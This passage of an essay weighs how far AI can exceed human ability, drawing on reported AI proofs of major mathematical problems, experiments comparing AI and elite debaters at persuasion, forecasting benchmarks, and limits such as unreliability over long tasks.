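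The most famous claims concern the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. One asks whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, September 2026) claims to prove that they can. In its proof, a fluid starts at rest, is subject only to a smooth outside force, and speeds up without limit in a finite time. The Clay Institute said the problem had "apparently been settled", but promised a slow review.

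The Lean version of this proof passes the computer's checks, so the remaining question is whether it proves what OpenAI says it does. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the result stands, but the written proof still needs to be checked separately.

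OpenAI also claimed in October to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. This is half of another Millennium problem; the other half, the "mass gap", remains open. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five outside physicists, convened by OpenAI, accepted the proof on 10 November. The committee had checked that the Lean code stated the right problem, but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which was still not public.

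The most thoroughly checked of these claims comes from a different company, Anthropic. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician there, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out. He had worked with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and no human has yet read all of it. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted it. Two tools had also confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's standard library, which experts had already vetted. The certificate describes this check, although Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* says that nobody outside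 the company had confirmed the statement.

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also claimed a Navier–Stokes breakdown with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that others can't fully check the claim yet because a file of numerical data needed for a key step is missing.

Some of these results may not hold up, but the claim that there is room above the human level doesn't depend on all of them. The Riemann proof and the five Erdős solutions would be enough to show that an AI, or a person working with one, can prove things that the best mathematicians had tried and failed to prove.

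### Two fields with perhaps little room

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think chess is a misleading example. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that human limitations allow AI to far outperform people in relatively few real tasks. In many others, they say, some error is unavoidable because the world is unpredictable, and trained humans are already close to the lowest possible error. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at two such tasks. One is forecasting geopolitical events, especially if the people work in teams with simple software, and the other is persuading people to act against their own interests.

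This is a precise version of the low-ceiling view, and researchers have since tested parts of it.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and humans try to change people's minds about British policy in typed conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after each conversation, and the table shows the average shift compared with a chat about something else.

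| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament among the public | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13.9 |

The coaching used the AI that had beaten the debaters. It showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but didn't produce a statistically significant improvement. The AI was ahead of the coached debaters by almost as much as they were ahead of random people. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was above the AI's average.

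In the main test, the AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers then made it write messages of human length at human speed, its advantage over the coached debaters fell to zero.

The number of checkable claims per conversation explains much of the difference, whether or not the claims were true. The unrestricted AI made about 37 and the slowed one about 12. But the coached debaters made only four or five and did as well as the slowed AI, so they must have had some other advantage.

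A further experiment measured behaviour. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to a barely measurable 0.4. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

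Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated such experiments in their essay, objecting that participants in many persuasion tests have nothing to lose, and that people often willingly give up a small bonus to charity. They are right that persuading someone to give a few pence to Save the Children is little evidence of whether an AI could talk them into ruining themselves, so their literal prediction survives. But their reason for it, that trained humans are already near the limit, now looks doubtful. If that were true of persuasion in general, the AI's effect should not have been 50% larger than that of world-class debaters.

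They accept that humans are slow, so they could also say that the AI won only through speed. But they think speed is irrelevant in most areas, and it decided this contest. The tie at human speed partly fits their view, because it suggests that people may already choose their words about as well as the AI does.

The forecasting evidence is weaker. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record, scored 0.081 on its ForecastBench test and the best language model scored 0.101. The models were improving by about 0.016 a year, which suggested they would match superforecasters in late 2026.

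AI systems have also entered the seasonal cups on the forecasting site Metaculus, where they answer the same questions as hundreds of people. A system built by the British company Mantic came eighth in summer 2025, and an AI system has since won a cup. These results show that AI can compete with very good human forecasters. They don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because it concerns teams of trained people with software, and because the winner of a single cup has usually been lucky as well as good.

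The pass-through test could settle this better than any single win. Even a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 on an event with a true probability of 70 per cent, so every set of questions has a lowest possible average score, which nobody knows in advance. If that limit is 0.075 for the ForecastBench questions, models' improvement will slow just after they pass the superforecasters. If models keep improving at the same rate and reach 0.05, Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong about how close people were to the limit.

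### Where the systems fall short

Solving a well-defined problem is only part of research. Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested more of it in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers on AI. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. Repeating one case with another company's model gave much the same result. Two cases are very few, and authors may be hard to please when someone else tackles their question. Still, a model that writes a research paper has to judge for itself whether the result matters, without the kind of check that Lean provides for mathematical proofs.

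AI systems are also unreliable over long tasks. Even on the Erdős problems that Astra solved, it often failed on another attempt. It solved problem 1 in two attempts out of four, and two other problems in only one out of three. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that AI agents fail at a roughly constant rate per hour of work. If so, a system that completes half of all 16-hour tasks would complete 80 per cent of tasks that take five hours, and could be trusted 99 per cent of the time only with tasks of about 14 minutes. (The lengths refer to how long a skilled human would take.)

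Unreliability matters less when results are easy to check. A system that proves a theorem on one attempt in three has about an 87 per cent chance of proving it at least once in five independent attempts, and Lean will reject the failures. This approach doesn't work for running a company, because nobody can run it five times and keep the best result.

High computing costs limit how widely people can use these systems, but they hardly count against the headroom claim, which is about capability, not efficiency. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated that the Navier–Stokes proof cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. This is a lot for one theorem, but many mathematicians had spent parts of their careers on the problem, and their salaries for that time would come to far more. Some of the Erdős proofs cost less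 than $300.

### Learning from human writing

A more serious worry is that language models get most of their knowledge from human writing, so perhaps they can combine and repeat the best human thinking but not go far beyond it.

Imitation alone can take a model somewhat beyond the people it learns from. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a chess model only on games by players rated up to 1,000, and it played at about 1,500. The players made different mistakes, so the model avoided many of them by choosing the most common move in a position. If each of 101 people independently picks the better of two moves 60 per cent of the time, the majority picks it about 98 per cent of the time. But this works only when people's mistakes differ. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 didn't get beyond them, so copying the best humans probably won't produce anything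 much better than they are.

To go beyond the human level, a system needs some way to learn from its own attempts. In Go, it can learn from whether it wins or loses. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to copy professional players, and it predicted their moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, yet AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within a day of training. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answer, so a model can try many approaches and learn from those that work. Computers can't check most essays, business plans or political decisions this way, so progress in them may well slow near the human level. That slowdown would reflect a limit on training, which engineers might find a way around, and would not be evidence that better business plans are impossible.

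The mathematical results also build on specific human ideas. According to Quanta Magazine, both teams working on fluid equations relied heavily on a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which builds a breakdown from an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's own version needed an outside force that wasn't smooth, and the AI's contribution was to make that force smooth. The Yang–Mills proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge chose the approach, though he says that Claude then "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps.

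Human mathematicians also build on one another's work, so doing this doesn't make the AI results less impressive than a human's. But the results don't show whether AI systems can come up with a fundamentally new approach, as Martínez-Zoroa did in his doctoral thesis. A good test would be to train a model only on mathematics written before a particular field existed, and see whether it invents that field.

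### Speed, number and quality

An AI system can outperform people because it thinks faster, because there are many copies of it, or because each step of its thinking is better. These advantages are easy to confuse, since all three produce more results in the same amount of time.

The persuasion experiment best separates speed from other advantages. When speed and message length were equal, the AI only tied with coached debaters, so its advantage came from speed and the longer messages that speed allows.

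In Go, researchers can separate speed from quality by stopping the program from looking ahead, so that AlphaGo Zero's network just picks the move that looks best. Silver and colleagues rated the network at 3,055 when it played this way, almost the same as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion 5–0 in 2015. So its judgement at a glance is roughly that of a professional who has had time to think, which no human can match. The other 2,130 points of AlphaGo Zero's full rating come from examining huge numbers of positions very quickly.

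The Navier–Stokes proof depended heavily on numbers. OpenAI says that the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once, that the proof took 88 hours, and that the agents produced about 130 billion tokens on the problem. If all of them worked throughout, that is

130,000,000,000 / (10,000 × 88 × 3,600) ≈ 41 tokens per second

for each agent, or about 30 words, which is some nine times as fast as a person speaks. The number of agents therefore multiplied the work by 10,000, and their speed by only about nine. A comparable human effort would be 10,000 mathematicians working together full-time for about five months. Nobody has ever tried that, so we can't say whether they would have succeeded. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished the existence proof by the 1990s. If he is right, what was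 missing there was mostly more people of the highest ability, although ten Balabans may be harder to find than 10,000 ordinary mathematicians.

The Erdős problems are better evidence of quality. Astra proved problem 126 in all four of its attempts. The official run took 16 hours and cost $247. At nine times human speed, that is about 144 hours of human work, or less than a month for one person. Astra could pass parts of the job to copies of itself, but the small budget limits how many it could have used. Experts could easily spend a few months on a problem that would earn them a paper in a leading journal, so speed and the number of copies are unlikely to explain why Astra solved it when no expert had.

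Breadth of knowledge may be part of the explanation. A model has read far more mathematics than any human could in a lifetime, and may notice that a technique from one field solves a problem in another. That is still an advantage in quality, because it affects what each copy can think of. But Astra failed on 63 of the 68 problems, so it had this advantage on only some problems, even within one part of mathematics.

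All three advantages count towards the headroom claim, but the distinction between them matters more for predicting which tasks machines will do far better than people. Speed and numbers help most where work can be divided up and checked, as in mathematics. They help much less where each step has to wait for an experiment, or where nobody can tell which of 10,000 suggestions is the good one.
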